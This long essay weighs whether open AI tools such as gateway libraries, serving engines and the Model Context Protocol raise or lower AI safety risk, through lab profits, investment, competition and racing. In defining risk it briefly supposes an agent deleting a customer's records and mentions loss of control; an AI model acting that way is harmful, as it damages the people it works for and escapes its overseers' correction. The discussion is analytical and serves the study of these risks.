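# Does speeding up the commercial adoption of AI through open tools raise or lower safety risk?

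## What open AI tools are, and the paths from tools to risk

Open AI tools are freely available programs for building, running, connecting or adapting AI systems. They are distinct from the AI models. Businesses that use AI use these tools widely. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* that 89% of firms in a 2026 survey for the software maker Mozilla used at least one open-source AI component.

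A programmer who has written a library that makes AI models easier to use and to swap might wonder whether publishing it would make AI more dangerous or less. With the library, a small firm could add a document reader to its product in an afternoon, and later switch to another company's model by editing a line or two. Publishing it would therefore speed the commercial adoption of AI, if only slightly. Some people who worry about AI safety would say this raises risk by drawing money and competition into AI development. Others would say it lowers risk by reducing the profits of the companies that build the most capable systems, which slows them down. Both effects are second-order, meaning that they depend on how customers, investors and rival companies respond.

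### The main kinds of open tool

Hers is a gateway library. Each AI company has its own format for requests and replies, so a developer who wants models from three companies would otherwise have to write and maintain three sets of code. A gateway library saves this work by translating between the formats behind a single interface. One example is LiteLLM, which had about 97 million downloads in the thirty days to mid-November 2026, according to pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026) page. The software directory OpenAlternative reports that Netflix uses it to offer its developers new models within a day of release.

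Engines for running models, such as vLLM, work at a lower level. They load a model onto graphics processors and serve many requests at once, so that expensive hardware does not sit idle. *The High-Throughput and Memory-Efficient inference and serving engine for LLMs* lists 412 contributors to vLLM's latest version, 0.34.0, and advertises an interface that matches OpenAI's. With such an interface, a firm can switch a program it wrote for OpenAI's paid service to a model on its own machines with few changes. PyPI Stats shows 67,233 downloads of vLLM in a day, but that count dates from version 0.12.0 and is probably stale.

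Agent frameworks help a developer arrange a model's work into many steps, in which it calls other software, tracks what it has done and passes jobs to other models. LangGraph, one such framework, had about 61 million downloads in thirty days, according to pepy.tech's *langgraph* (2026) page.

A connection standard is a shared set of rules that AI applications use to reach outside data and software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. If ten applications each need the same hundred outside services, they require a thousand separate connections without a standard but only 110 implementations with one, because each application and each service implements the rules once. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a tracker that its author updates monthly, reports a total of about 656 million downloads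 of the protocol's two main development kits in the thirty days to mid-November 2026. In July, the protocol's maintainers had reported close to half a billion a month in a release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Finally, fine-tuning libraries let a developer adjust an existing model with extra training on a modest amount of data. Hugging Face's PEFT does this with less computation by training only a small set of numbers. It had about 8.8 million downloads in thirty days as of roughly May 2026, according to pypilb.vercel.app's *peft* page. Unsloth's developers claim on PyPI, the public index of Python software, that their rival library trains models twice as fast with 70% less graphics memory.

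Download counts are a crude measure of adoption. The totals for LiteLLM and LangGraph include downloads by automated systems that fetch a fresh copy every time they test a program, so one busy company can account for thousands. The counts also fluctuate. Downloads of the Model Context Protocol's Python kit fell by 30% between August and September 2026, by the tracker's count, while new listings of services that use the protocol rose by more than 80%. The figures show that these tools are very widely used, but not how many firms or products use them. LiteLLM has eleven times as many downloads as PEFT, but that doesn't make it eleven times as important commercially.

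### How tools differ from open-weight models

An open-weight model differs from a gateway library, which needs a model to answer questions. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer arrives at by training, and they determine what the model can do. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

Most research on openness in AI concerns weights, and only part of it applies to tools. For example, someone who misuses a closed model through a gateway library is still the seller's customer, so the seller can watch for abuse and cut off access. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, is on the opposite side of the debate but makes the same underlying point in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), arguing that the power to revoke access comes from the contract with the customer, not from the model.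 Findings about what people do with downloaded weights, where no one can monitor them, are therefore weak evidence about a gateway library whose users mostly call closed models. They are better evidence about engines and fine-tuning libraries, which are most useful to people who already have weights.

The effect of open tools on closed labs' revenue is harder to judge. Open-weight models compete with closed ones, whereas many open tools work with both. Anthropic sells closed models, yet it wrote the Model Context Protocol, a connection standard, and gave it away. In December 2025 it handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software projects. Anthropic probably would not have done this if it had expected to lose sales. Evidence that open-weight models push prices down is therefore not evidence that a connection standard does, and such a standard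 may well increase a closed lab's revenue.

Yet the two are linked, because weights are hard to use without tools. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from access to it, which depends on how much the model costs to run, how easy it is to use and how useful it is. Its example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that is free to download but takes at least eight high-end graphics processors to run on one's own hardware, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. An engine that needs less memory, or an interface that a novice can operate, widens access without any new release. Solaiman and colleagues add that good interfaces also widen access to closed models, and that they help malicious users with few computer skills as well as everyone else.

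Mozilla's survey points the same way. Of the organisations that adopted open models, 51% got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The firm that ran the survey, quoted by Mozilla, blames missing infrastructure and immature tooling. If so, better open tools would shift some use towards open-weight models, and evidence about those models would then be indirectly relevant to the tools. But the survey did not test this explanation, and caution about suppliers or legal liability could explain part of the gap.

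### What risk means here

Risk means two things in this debate. The first is accidents and misuse involving today's systems, such as an agent deleting a customer's records or a fraudster using a chatbot to write malicious code. The second is catastrophe from much more capable systems later. The central case is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems they have made, but this category also includes things like AI help with weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

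A single tool can raise one kind of risk and lower another. For example, a library might lead to a run of small accidents this year that leave firms and regulators better prepared for stronger systems. A claim that a tool "raises risk" should therefore specify which risk.

### Five paths from tool to risk

There are five routes by which a free tool could plausibly change either sort of risk.

1. It can bring in revenue and investment. When building on AI is cheap, more firms pay for access to models, and the money (along with investors' hopes of more) pays for the training of stronger ones.
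2. It can lower switching costs and thin out margins. A customer who can leave at no expense has little reason to pay much above cost, which leaves AI companies less to spend on their next model; the proposal to cut the labs' profits with a gateway library relies on this.
3. It can make weaker models sufficient. With good software around it, a cheaper model may do work that would otherwise have gone to a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence.
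4. It can bring experience forward. Firms, regulators and the public meet the failures of AI systems earlier, while those systems are still fairly weak.
5. It can multiply the systems in operation, and each of them can fail or fall to an attacker. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol alone published 87 security advisories between January and mid-November 2026, 39 of them high or critical.

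One download of a gateway library can affect risk through both revenue and margins, and the two effects work in opposite directions. A firm that builds its first AI product on the library becomes a new customer for the labs, but one that can leave. Vercel, which runs a commercial gateway, describes changing models there as "a one-line change" in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The firm doesn't have to rewrite its code, but the library doesn't help it test whether the new model does the job as well or adapt workflows tuned to the old model's behaviour. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, lists such workflows among the reasons teams stay with a more expensive supplier.

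There is some evidence for the path through weaker models. Mozilla reports that changing the harness, the software around a model, can alter performance more than changing the model. Shrivastava describes a case in which an outside developer's harness beat an AI laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months the laboratory had fitted its harness to its newest model and retaken the lead. Good tools can evidently improve a given model's performance, but they improve frontier models too, and a company that makes both the model and the harness may keep the larger share of the gain. Data on how buyers respond to prices are needed to tell whether they then spend less on the best models.

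### What interviews with developers found

Direct research on open tools is scarce. The main study is *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (2022), by Max Langenkamp, then a master's student at MIT, and Daniel Yue, a doctoral student at Harvard Business School. They interviewed 23 practitioners who build machine learning systems and added case studies of particular projects. In a summary of the research, Langenkamp and his thesis supervisor, Hadfield-Menell, report that all the interviewees called open tools a crucial part of their work.

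They group what they heard into three effects. The first is standardisation, in which a field settles on one tool or technique. In 2016 several frameworks for writing neural networks had large followings; by 2022 every interviewee used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and TensorFlow had copied PyTorch's style of programming because users found it easier. Second, experimentation became easier, partly because the tools save hours of debugging and partly because a more flexible way of writing networks makes new designs feasible. Third, the tools created communities in which users became contributors and some contributors got jobs with the sponsoring company.

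Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also found that large companies fund open tools because the tools help them hire, give them indirect control over the technology and add value to what they already sell, such as cloud computing. This fits the view that tools complement the labs' products. The interviews also suggested that tools influence the direction of research as well as its speed. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had far better free software than its alternatives, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell suspect that this convenience explains some of its dominance.

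Interviews like these can reveal a mechanism but cannot measure its effect. Nobody compared developers who had the tools with similar developers who did not, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened if the rival methods had received equal support. Enthusiastic users may also overrate their tools. The interviews mostly covered the frameworks of 2022, before the Model Context Protocol existed. They did not cover paying customers or the labs' margins, so they provide little evidence about the paths through revenue and competition. Easier experimentation speeds up research directly, without involving customers, so a programmer whose library is popular with researchers would have to count that effect separately.

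The passage on risk is short, and its strongest claim is about models. It argues that doubling the number of openly available models would more than double the risk of harm. Open models have changed quickly since Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell gave an 80% chance that none of the five largest publicly disclosed language models of 2023 to 2027 would be open. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released open weights for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, which is probably among the largest disclosed.

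### How much use and revenue goes to open models

Market figures exist for models but not for tools. Mozilla said in July 2026 that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue, but the two figures cover different periods. The one-third figure is a share of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, on the gateway service OpenRouter in late 2025. Shrivastava explains that the 4% covers May to September 2025, when open models had about a fifth of use on OpenRouter. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* therefore cites the same report for 20% of use and 4% of revenue.

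The second pairing fits the reported price gap better. If open models have 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, their price per token is a sixth of the closed models' price, as Nagle reports from the underlying research. A third of tokens with 4% of revenue would imply a nearly twelvefold gap.

Both figures are now out of date. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by OpenRouter's head of insights, Walker, gives open-weight models about 60% of tokens and 26% of spending for autumn 2026. The climb is even faster on Vercel's gateway, as shown together by its July data, TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

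| Platform and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% | Shrivastava |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | TechCentral.ie |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | about 23% | Banyan Hill |
| OpenRouter, autumn 2026 | about 60% | 26% | Walker |

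The direction is clear enough, but the data come from two gateways that cover a small part of the market. OpenRouter handled nearly 1% of world spending on model access when Nagle wrote, and open models probably do better there than elsewhere, because people who sign up to a gateway want to be able to switch models. Counting tokens also overstates how widely open models are used, since coding assistants and other agents use tokens by the million, often on cheap open models. Closed models still led OpenRouter by number of requests in Mozilla's data. But the gateways also miss some use of open models, by firms that run them on their own machines with an engine such as vLLM and pay no model company anything.

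## The argument that open tools lower risk by cutting AI labs' profits

The idea that a free gateway library could make AI safer comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Ebenezer Dukakis posted *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs* there, probably in October 2024, since people replying mentioned an approaching US election. Dukakis thought slowing AI development would be valuable and looked for a new way to do it because earlier efforts had achieved little.

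### The gateway-library proposal

The argument begins with the fact that OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, so it could keep training large models only if investors kept funding it. Investors would do that only if they expected an eventual profit, and OpenAI cannot make a profit unless it charges more for its models than the computing costs. Dukakis sees two ways for it to do so. It could have a model that nobody else can match, or it could rely on switching costs, because a firm that has written its application around OpenAI's interface may keep paying for a merely adequate model to avoid the trouble of rewriting.

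Free gateway libraries, one for each major programming language, would remove the second way. Ideally they would also even out differences between models, such as how they respond to prompts and how they make things up. AI companies would then compete mostly on price, their profits would fall, and investors would find them less attractive.

Much of the software already existed. LiteLLM had about 13,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with about 80,000 for Django, a popular web framework that similarly lets developers switch databases. Dukakis therefore suggested giving talks about LiteLLM, improving it and writing equivalents for languages other than Python. LiteLLM's wide use by late 2026 suggests that this part of the plan has largely happened, whatever the users' motives.

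Dukakis also suggests tools that apply test-driven development to prompts. In test-driven development, a programmer writes an automatic test first and then writes code until it passes. If a developer splits a job into very small steps and tests each one, a weaker model may complete a job it would otherwise have failed, so the firm has less need of the best model. Gateway libraries make it easy to change models but don't check whether the new one does the job, which these tests would do. The replies describe a service that sends each request to the cheapest model that passes the customer's tests. Few businesses would then pay extra for an only slightly cleverer model.

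Dukakis admits that the plan could backfire by speeding up commercial adoption "a little bit", but guesses that this effect would be small. No estimate supports the guess, though whether the plan raises or lowers risk overall depends on it. The risk of backfiring is greater for the testing tools, because they make AI useful to firms that could not previously rely on it.

A commenter doubted the step about investors, arguing that they are betting OpenAI will one day have far better models than anyone else and care little whether today's customers can easily leave. The commenter thought that making it effortless to leave OpenAI would cut its valuation by less than 10%. The reply was that a company losing billions a year must keep finding new investors, and will sooner or later reach some who ask about profits and competition. The commenter also noted that OpenAI's rivals already have strong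 reasons to make switching easy, and that Anthropic had built an interface much like OpenAI's. If so, one more free library makes less difference, compared with what would have happened anyway, than easy switching does as a whole.

### A model of the incentive to upgrade

Jessica Taylor expressed the profit argument mathematically in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (2024), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name jessicata. She writes about open-weight models, not tools, and by "race" she means spending money on training ever more capable models.

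Let x be the amount spent on training the best open model, and y the larger amount that a company has spent on a closed one. A function f turns a training bill into the value, in dollars a day, that a customer gets from the resulting model. The open model is free, so a customer who can have f(x) for nothing will pay at most f(y) − f(x) a day for the closed one. With n identical customers and m days of sales, the company's revenue is

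n·m·(f(y) − f(x)).

A better open model raises f(x) and lowers this revenue. But a company deciding whether to train a new model compares its revenue with the new model and its revenue without it. Suppose that it could upgrade to a model that costs z, which is more than y. The gain is

n·m·(f(z) − f(x)) − n·m·(f(y) − f(x)) = n·m·(f(z) − f(y)).

As long as the open model doesn't improve, it lowers the company's profits without changing how much the company would gain from the upgrade.

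The result changes if the company expects the open model to overtake its current product. Say that after k days the open model improves to x′, which is better than y but worse than z. If the company has not upgraded, it earns nothing from then on, because nobody pays for a model that is worse than a free one. If it upgrades at once, it earns f(z) − f(x) per customer per day for k days and f(z) − f(x′) after that. The gain from upgrading is then

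n·k·(f(z) − f(y)) + n·(m − k)·(f(z) − f(x′)),

which is smaller than before by n·(m − k)·(f(x′) − f(y)).

As an invented example, suppose there are one million customers over a 365-day year. The open model is worth $10 a day to each customer, the current closed model $13 and the upgraded closed model $20.

| What the open model does | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with the upgrade | Gain |
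|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $10 | $1.095 billion | $3.65 billion | $2.555 billion |
| Reaches $12 on day 100 | $0.565 billion | $3.12 billion | $2.555 billion |
| Reaches $14 on day 100 | $0.3 billion | $2.59 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Reaches $20 on day 100 | $0.3 billion | $1 billion | $0.7 billion |

If an open model improves to $12, the company loses over half a billion dollars in revenue whether or not it upgrades, so its gain from upgrading doesn't change. At $14 the gain falls by about a tenth. If the upgrade costs $2.4 billion to train, the company will go ahead in the first two cases but not in the last two. It has to decide in advance, based on what it expects, so merely announcing a strong open model can deter the upgrade.

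Taylor lists what the model omits, including uncertainty about open releases, specialised models, the prestige of a release, and rivalry among a few large companies. The model has only one closed lab, but she argues that adding competitors would tend to weaken the incentive to upgrade even more, because two labs with equal models would undercut each other until neither made a profit. That holds while their models are equal, but a lab upgrades to get ahead of its rivals.

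She also ignores the cost of running the models because she takes it to be small next to revenue, which is doubtful. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives the example of a provider that spends 50 cents on computing for every dollar of sales, and notes that open-weight models cost money to run too. But the omission changes her result only if the two models cost different amounts to run. If they cost the same, the customer has to cover that cost either way, and the most the lab can earn on top of it is still f(y) − f(x).

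### Ball and Lambert after Kimi K3

In July 2026, the same economic argument came from someone who disliked its implications. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had just unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that, on Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5. In Taylor's terms, an open model had passed f(y) but not yet reached f(z).

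Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, responded on X. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down, and wondered why people who want faster progress were so pleased with them. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that he refined the claim when critics pressed him. He said that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do but slow the advance of the best models, because companies will not spend billions on a training run if a free model soon matches the result. Neil Chilson, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to use is also a form of acceleration. That is a fair point about what the word means, but it doesn't address Ball's claim about investment.

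Ball regards the slowdown as a loss. He expects that private companies would eventually stop paying for frontier models and the state would provide them as a public good, a future he calls "a dystopian hellscape". Ball works for OpenAI, which sells closed models, and Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, compared him to a taco company warning about a new brand of taco. Zvi Mowshowitz defends Ball in *On Kimi K3*, noting that the post is consistent with Ball's views before he joined OpenAI.

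Nathan Lambert has the opposite background, having built open models at the research institute Ai2. In *Kimi K3*, a piece in his newsletter Interconnects, he quotes Ball's claim and agrees with it. He argues that strong open models slow closed labs by cutting their margins, which leaves them less profit to put into the next model and makes it harder to raise money because investors lower their estimates of what the companies will eventually be worth. Lambert welcomes this because he thinks society would benefit from having more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring and from power being less concentrated in a few labs, while cheap models spread the benefits of AI through the economy. He doesn't expect the effect to be dramatic, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will still be among the most valuable companies in the world.

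An OpenAI employee and a builder of open models agree on the direction of the effect but disagree about whether it is good. Their agreement is some evidence for the effect because their interests differ, but neither estimates its size, and both argue from theory rather than from observed cuts in spending.

Lambert complicates his own case with the condition that the best models stay closed for several months before the public gets open ones of similar strength. He thinks this delay is very safe because it leaves time to find and fix harms. He estimated the gap at six to nine months before K3 and perhaps three to five after it. Scott Alexander relies on the same delay in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he estimates it at about six months. In Taylor's model, the gap between the closed model and the open one is also what the lab gets paid for. Open weights that narrow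 the gap therefore reduce both the labs' income and the time available to find and fix harms.

### Reasons to race that do not depend on profit

One of Taylor's commenters gave the example of Alice, whose company has the best open model. Alice would like AI progress to slow down, but she also wants to keep her lead, for prestige or future market share, so when Bob releases a great open model, she releases her next one sooner. Another commenter imagined a lab that cares about profit and also, a little, about not pushing the frontier forward. Such a lab might aim to stay just ahead of the best open model, so every open release would lead it to build a more capable one. A reply pointed out that this requires the lab to value a small lead disproportionately. If the lab's reluctance grows in proportion to its lead, it acts like a tax on revenue and Taylor's conclusion still holds. The second commenter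 accepted this but thought real organisations do have such uneven preferences.

Ball himself gives a commercial reason for labs to hurry. In a June 2026 passage quoted in Willison (2026), he writes that a lab recoups much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before others catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. He was objecting to government limits on access to new models. With the figures above, a week's delay in the upgrade costs the company $49 million as long as the open model does not improve.

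This is compatible with Taylor's result because a lab decides separately whether to train a model and when to release it. A lab that expects a strong open rival has less reason to begin an expensive training run. Once it has paid for the run, however, it has a strong reason to release the model before the rival arrives, and it could cut safety testing short to do so. The same open model could therefore lead to fewer training runs, which would lower the risk of catastrophe from later systems, and to hastier releases, which would raise the risk from present ones.

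Lower profits may also take a long time to change AI labs' plans. Another commenter on Taylor's post observed that people who manage to launch a start-up are mostly very confident that they will succeed. They will not stop training models as soon as it becomes hard to make money, and until they do, the pressure to stay ahead speeds them up.

Governments care about profit even less. A commenter imagined a Chinese government that believes it is too far behind in AI to catch up, so it spends its money on other ways of protecting itself. If the country's researchers then learned enough from an open model to get close to the frontier, spending much more on AI would look worthwhile. Someone objected that the same could happen to a company that is behind. That's true, but the open model also reduces what the company could earn by catching up, and a government has little reason to care about that.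 The commenter suggested that a government might believe the first country to get far enough ahead wins everything, in which case a fall in the price of AI services would hardly matter to it.

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a partial answer. If rivals can quickly steal the weights of the winning system, the winner does not stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. By the same reasoning, a state has less reason to race if its lead will soon become public. But a government that thought it had a decisive system would be very unlikely to publish it, so the reasoning applies much better to leaks and thefts than to models that companies choose to give away.

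### Catching up, and where the profit goes

The first omission Taylor lists is that open models may make closed ones easier to train. Mowshowitz thinks this mattered historically because open releases let everyone build on everyone else's work and helped other companies catch up. He accepts that openness also reduces the financial reward for innovation, but thinks that effect would dominate mainly if the law forced companies to publish their frontier models.

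A laggard might learn from the weights or from the published methods. Alexander is fairly relaxed about the weights. He recalls that people who worried about openness in 2016 assumed that anyone who had a leading system could become a leading lab. Training has turned out to take so much computing power that most people can use an open model but cannot improve it.

Methods spread more easily. Lambert traces one family of designs, which changes how a model handles long texts, from academic work in late 2024 to frontier-scale models, including K3, by mid-2026. Moonshot says K3's design changes, together with better training and data, made it about two and a half times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. Many companies publish methods without releasing weights, so open weights are not solely responsible for this spread, but companies that release weights often explain how they made them.

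The last objection accepts that models will become interchangeable but denies that this will hurt the labs. *Open-source communism*, a July 2026 reply to Ball on Substack, compares model weights to programming languages. Google gives away its language Dart and profits from what developers build on it, and nobody thinks free languages have stopped large software companies from raising money. On this view, as the gap between models narrows, customers will choose by the surrounding product, and American labs will win on integrations and tools. Spending data in *Kimi*, by the venture capital firm Wing, offer some support. It reports that Anthropic receives 61% of gateway spending with 32% of the tokens, and attributes this more to Anthropic's products than to its models.

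Mowshowitz grants that large companies give software away as infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but presumes that this would not make financial sense at the present level of AI spending. The comparison with programming languages has the same weakness, because Google can pay for Dart out of a tiny part of its other income, whereas a lab has to earn back the cost of a frontier model from the model itself or from products built on it. The objection may well be right that the labs will survive, as Lambert also expects, but it does not show that they would earn as much as they would without open competitors.

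### Which steps hold for tools alone

The first steps of the proposal, that large training runs need investors and that investors want prices above computing cost, concern the labs and don't depend on any particular tool. The proposal also needs the library to remove switching costs, but a library removes only some of them. In *What Inference Provider Lock-In Actually Looks Like in Production*, an article for the hosting company DigitalOcean, Kurup (2026) warns that only the connection itself becomes portable.

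Suppose, though, that a library did remove the whole switching cost. Taylor's model has no such cost, but it is easy to add one. If leaving the lab costs each customer the equivalent of $2 a day, the lab can charge $2 a day more before anyone leaves. In the example this is worth $730 million a year, and a perfect gateway library would eliminate it. But the lab can charge the extra $2 with or without the upgrade, so it cancels out of the gain from upgrading, just as the open model did. As long as the open model doesn't improve, the lab gains $2.555 billion by upgrading whether or not the library exists. The library therefore leaves the lab with less money for training but just as much reason to train. It weakens the incentive too only if the open model overtakes the lab's current product. In that case, without the library, customers who find it hard to leave would keep paying a little for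 an outdated model.

The result is less reassuring with a second closed lab. Suppose each lab has a million customers and a $13 model, and offers the other's customers a price that just covers computing. Without the library, the $2 switching cost lets each lab charge its own customers $2 a day above cost. With the library, neither can charge anything above cost. Now suppose one lab upgrades to the $20 model. Without the library, it can charge its own customers $9 a day above cost and its rival's customers $5, since they need a discount to cover the switching cost. With the library, it can charge everyone $7. Its total profit is $14 million a day in both cases. The library therefore raises the gain from upgrading from $12 million a day to $14 million, because it eliminates the profit a lab would make without upgrading.

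The effect of easy switching on training therefore depends on what holds the labs back. If they are short of money, lower profits across the industry should slow them, as Dukakis hopes. If they can raise as much as they like from investors who are betting on a single winner, as the commenter on the proposal believed, then easy switching mostly increases the reward for being first. A gateway library can't reduce Dukakis's other source of profit, a model that nobody else can match. Only better rival models, or the test-driven tools that let firms manage with a worse model, would reduce it.

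Gateway libraries have one advantage over open weights as a way to reduce the labs' profits. They lower prices without giving anyone a new capability. A government that is behind in AI learns nothing about training from LiteLLM, so the closed labs' technical lead, and the warning time it provides, does not shrink.

Other open tools share this advantage to different degrees. If profit moves to integrations, connection standards become more important, because a service connected through the Model Context Protocol will work with any lab's model that supports the protocol. This could weaken the labs' hold on customers where *Open-source communism* expects it to be strongest, though Anthropic evidently did not fear that when it gave the protocol away. Serving engines and fine-tuning libraries have effects more like those of open weights. An engine that halves the cost of running an open model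 makes that model better value, which amounts to raising f(x) in Taylor's formula. The profit argument then applies to the engine almost as it does to the model, and so do the objections about governments and laggards.

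## The argument that open tools raise risk by speeding investment and competition

The opposing argument is that a gateway library brings AI companies new customers as well as the losses Dukakis counted. Suppose a hospital group has never used AI because connecting a model to its records would take two programmers three months. With a free library and a connection standard, the job takes a week, and the group starts paying a lab to use its model. The lab may earn only a thin margin on this customer, but without the tools it would have earned nothing. When thousands of firms do the same, the labs have more revenue to show investors, investors put more money into training, and good salaries draw more researchers and programmers into the field. Stronger models then arrive sooner, and they find buyers faster because the software for using them already exists.

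The harm comes from having less time for safety work. Companies can spend extra money on processors and staff almost at once, which speeds up work on capabilities. Some safety work is harder to hurry, because researchers can't study a system before it exists and governments often take years to write and pass a law. If dangerous systems come a year early, there is a year less for this work, and a company with rivals close behind can't easily wait for it to catch up.

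The argument is compatible with Taylor's result that a static open model doesn't change a lab's incentive to upgrade. In her formula, the gain from upgrading is proportional to the number of customers, so a tool that brings in 10% more customers raises the gain by 10%, provided the new customers value better models as much as existing ones do.

Some investors describe the same chain of events with approval. The venture capital firm a16z argues in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that open AI lets people innovate without asking permission, strengthens competition and lowers prices, which leads to tools that serve more uses and more people. Someone who fears a catastrophe could agree that open AI has all these effects and still regret them.

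### Evidence that free software attracts money and people

The best estimates of how open tools affect start-ups cover software in general. In *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, Nagle and Greenstein (2020) compared countries by how much code their residents contributed to GitHub. They estimated that 1% more contributions led to 0.1% to 0.5% more technology start-ups in the country, 0.6% more financing deals and 0.97% more money raised. Rich countries with many engineers would have more open-source activity and more start-ups anyway, so the researchers used instrumental variables, which are outside factors that should affect start-ups only through open-source activity. In the published version, Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023) find that start-ups increase the following year, but only in countries that already have enough skilled people. They say they cannot reject a causal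 interpretation, which is weaker than establishing one.

These figures measure the writing of open software, so a firm that installs LiteLLM without changing it adds nothing to them. If founders or investors went where the programmers were, part of one country's gain may also be another's loss, and the world total would rise by less.

The prospect of funding may also lead start-ups to use open software. Roche (2021) followed 160,065 American start-ups and found that they became more active on GitHub in the year before their first funding round and less active in the year after. The activity that grew most relied on technology from outside the firm. Open tools may have helped these firms build something worth funding, or the founders may have been trying to impress investors. In the second case, the tools did less to create the investment than the timing suggests.

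*The State of Commercial Open Source 2025* (Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro, 2025) reports that venture capitalists put an average of $9 billion a year into companies built on open-source software, in about 250 deals. Lavergne works for an investor, Serena. The largest 2024 deals in the report include $11 billion for xAI and $600 million for Mistral, which both train their own large models, so the total is weak evidence of how much investment a free tool attracts.

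The evidence about talent is more direct. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell searched the job site Indeed and found over 15,000 advertisements that mentioned deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and eight for automated planning, two other approaches to AI. They think free tools explain part of the gap. PyTorch was easy to use and had a large community, so many companies could apply deep learning, which created jobs and made the skill worth learning. The most popular open tool for automated planning, FastDownward, was awkward to install, and searching the web for an error message usually turned up nothing useful. The tools can't explain the whole gap, because deep learning also worked better on many problems.

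Free alternatives have not obviously reduced spending on closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) tracks use of AI models on OpenRouter after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly in January 2025. By July 2026, the four leading American labs' share of tokens had fallen from 64% to 23%, but weekly use of their closed models had risen nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares this with the 1990s, when free web-server software helped make the commercial internet possible and so created demand for paid databases and cloud computing.

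That history supports the view that free components enlarge the market for the paid ones. The view fits tools, which mostly complement closed models, better than it fits open models. But Taboga's figures can't show that R1 caused any of the growth, because models also improved greatly over those eighteen months. And since agents use so many tokens, a forty-fold rise in tokens doesn't mean a forty-fold rise in customers or revenue.

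### Bostrom's analysis of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the most careful academic treatment of the argument. By openness he mostly means promptly publishing source code, platforms, algorithms and scientific ideas, so his analysis applies more directly to open tools than later work on model weights does.

In the short run, Bostrom expects openness to spread existing techniques to more people at little cost. He thinks this effect is good on balance but small, since so much is already public. Over a longer period, openness could also change how much companies spend on research. If a rule or a social norm forced every developer to publish, companies would earn less from new ideas and might invest less, although researchers would also waste less effort repeating each other's work. Bostrom can't tell which effect would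 be larger. When a single developer chooses to publish, other companies' incentives change little, so he thinks the most likely result is faster progress.

A programmer with a library to publish is in the same position as this single developer. Bostrom notes an exception, from an economic model by Saint-Paul. Under some assumptions, a charitable gift of free technology displaces so much commercial innovation that growth slows. Bostrom is most confident that openness speeds progress when the work is theoretical or improves a process, and less confident when it is a product that competes with commercial ones. A gateway library improves a process, but it also competes with commercial gateways such as Vercel's.

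In Bostrom's long-run analysis, faster AI progress leaves less time to solve the control problem, which is how to design very advanced AI so that it does what its designers intend. More openness might speed safety research less than other AI research, because safety researchers would probably share most of their results anyway. But Bostrom expects a marginal increase in openness to have at most a "modest" influence on the speed of AI development, and he puts much more weight on competition.

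If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the frontier when the most dangerous systems arrive. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is working. A developer with a two-year lead could wait that long and stay ahead, but one whose nearest rival is two months behind would lose the lead, possibly to somebody less careful. A short lead creates the same problem if making a system safe reduces its performance. Bostrom gives the example of a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a long lead could accept.

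More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. As an illustration, if each developer independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

In a footnote, Bostrom gives a simple model of why secrecy favours large groups. Suppose that a researcher finds any particular key idea at a rate of r per year, and that building advanced AI takes k such ideas. A group of n people working for y years finds all of them with probability

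(1 − e^(−r·n·y))^k.

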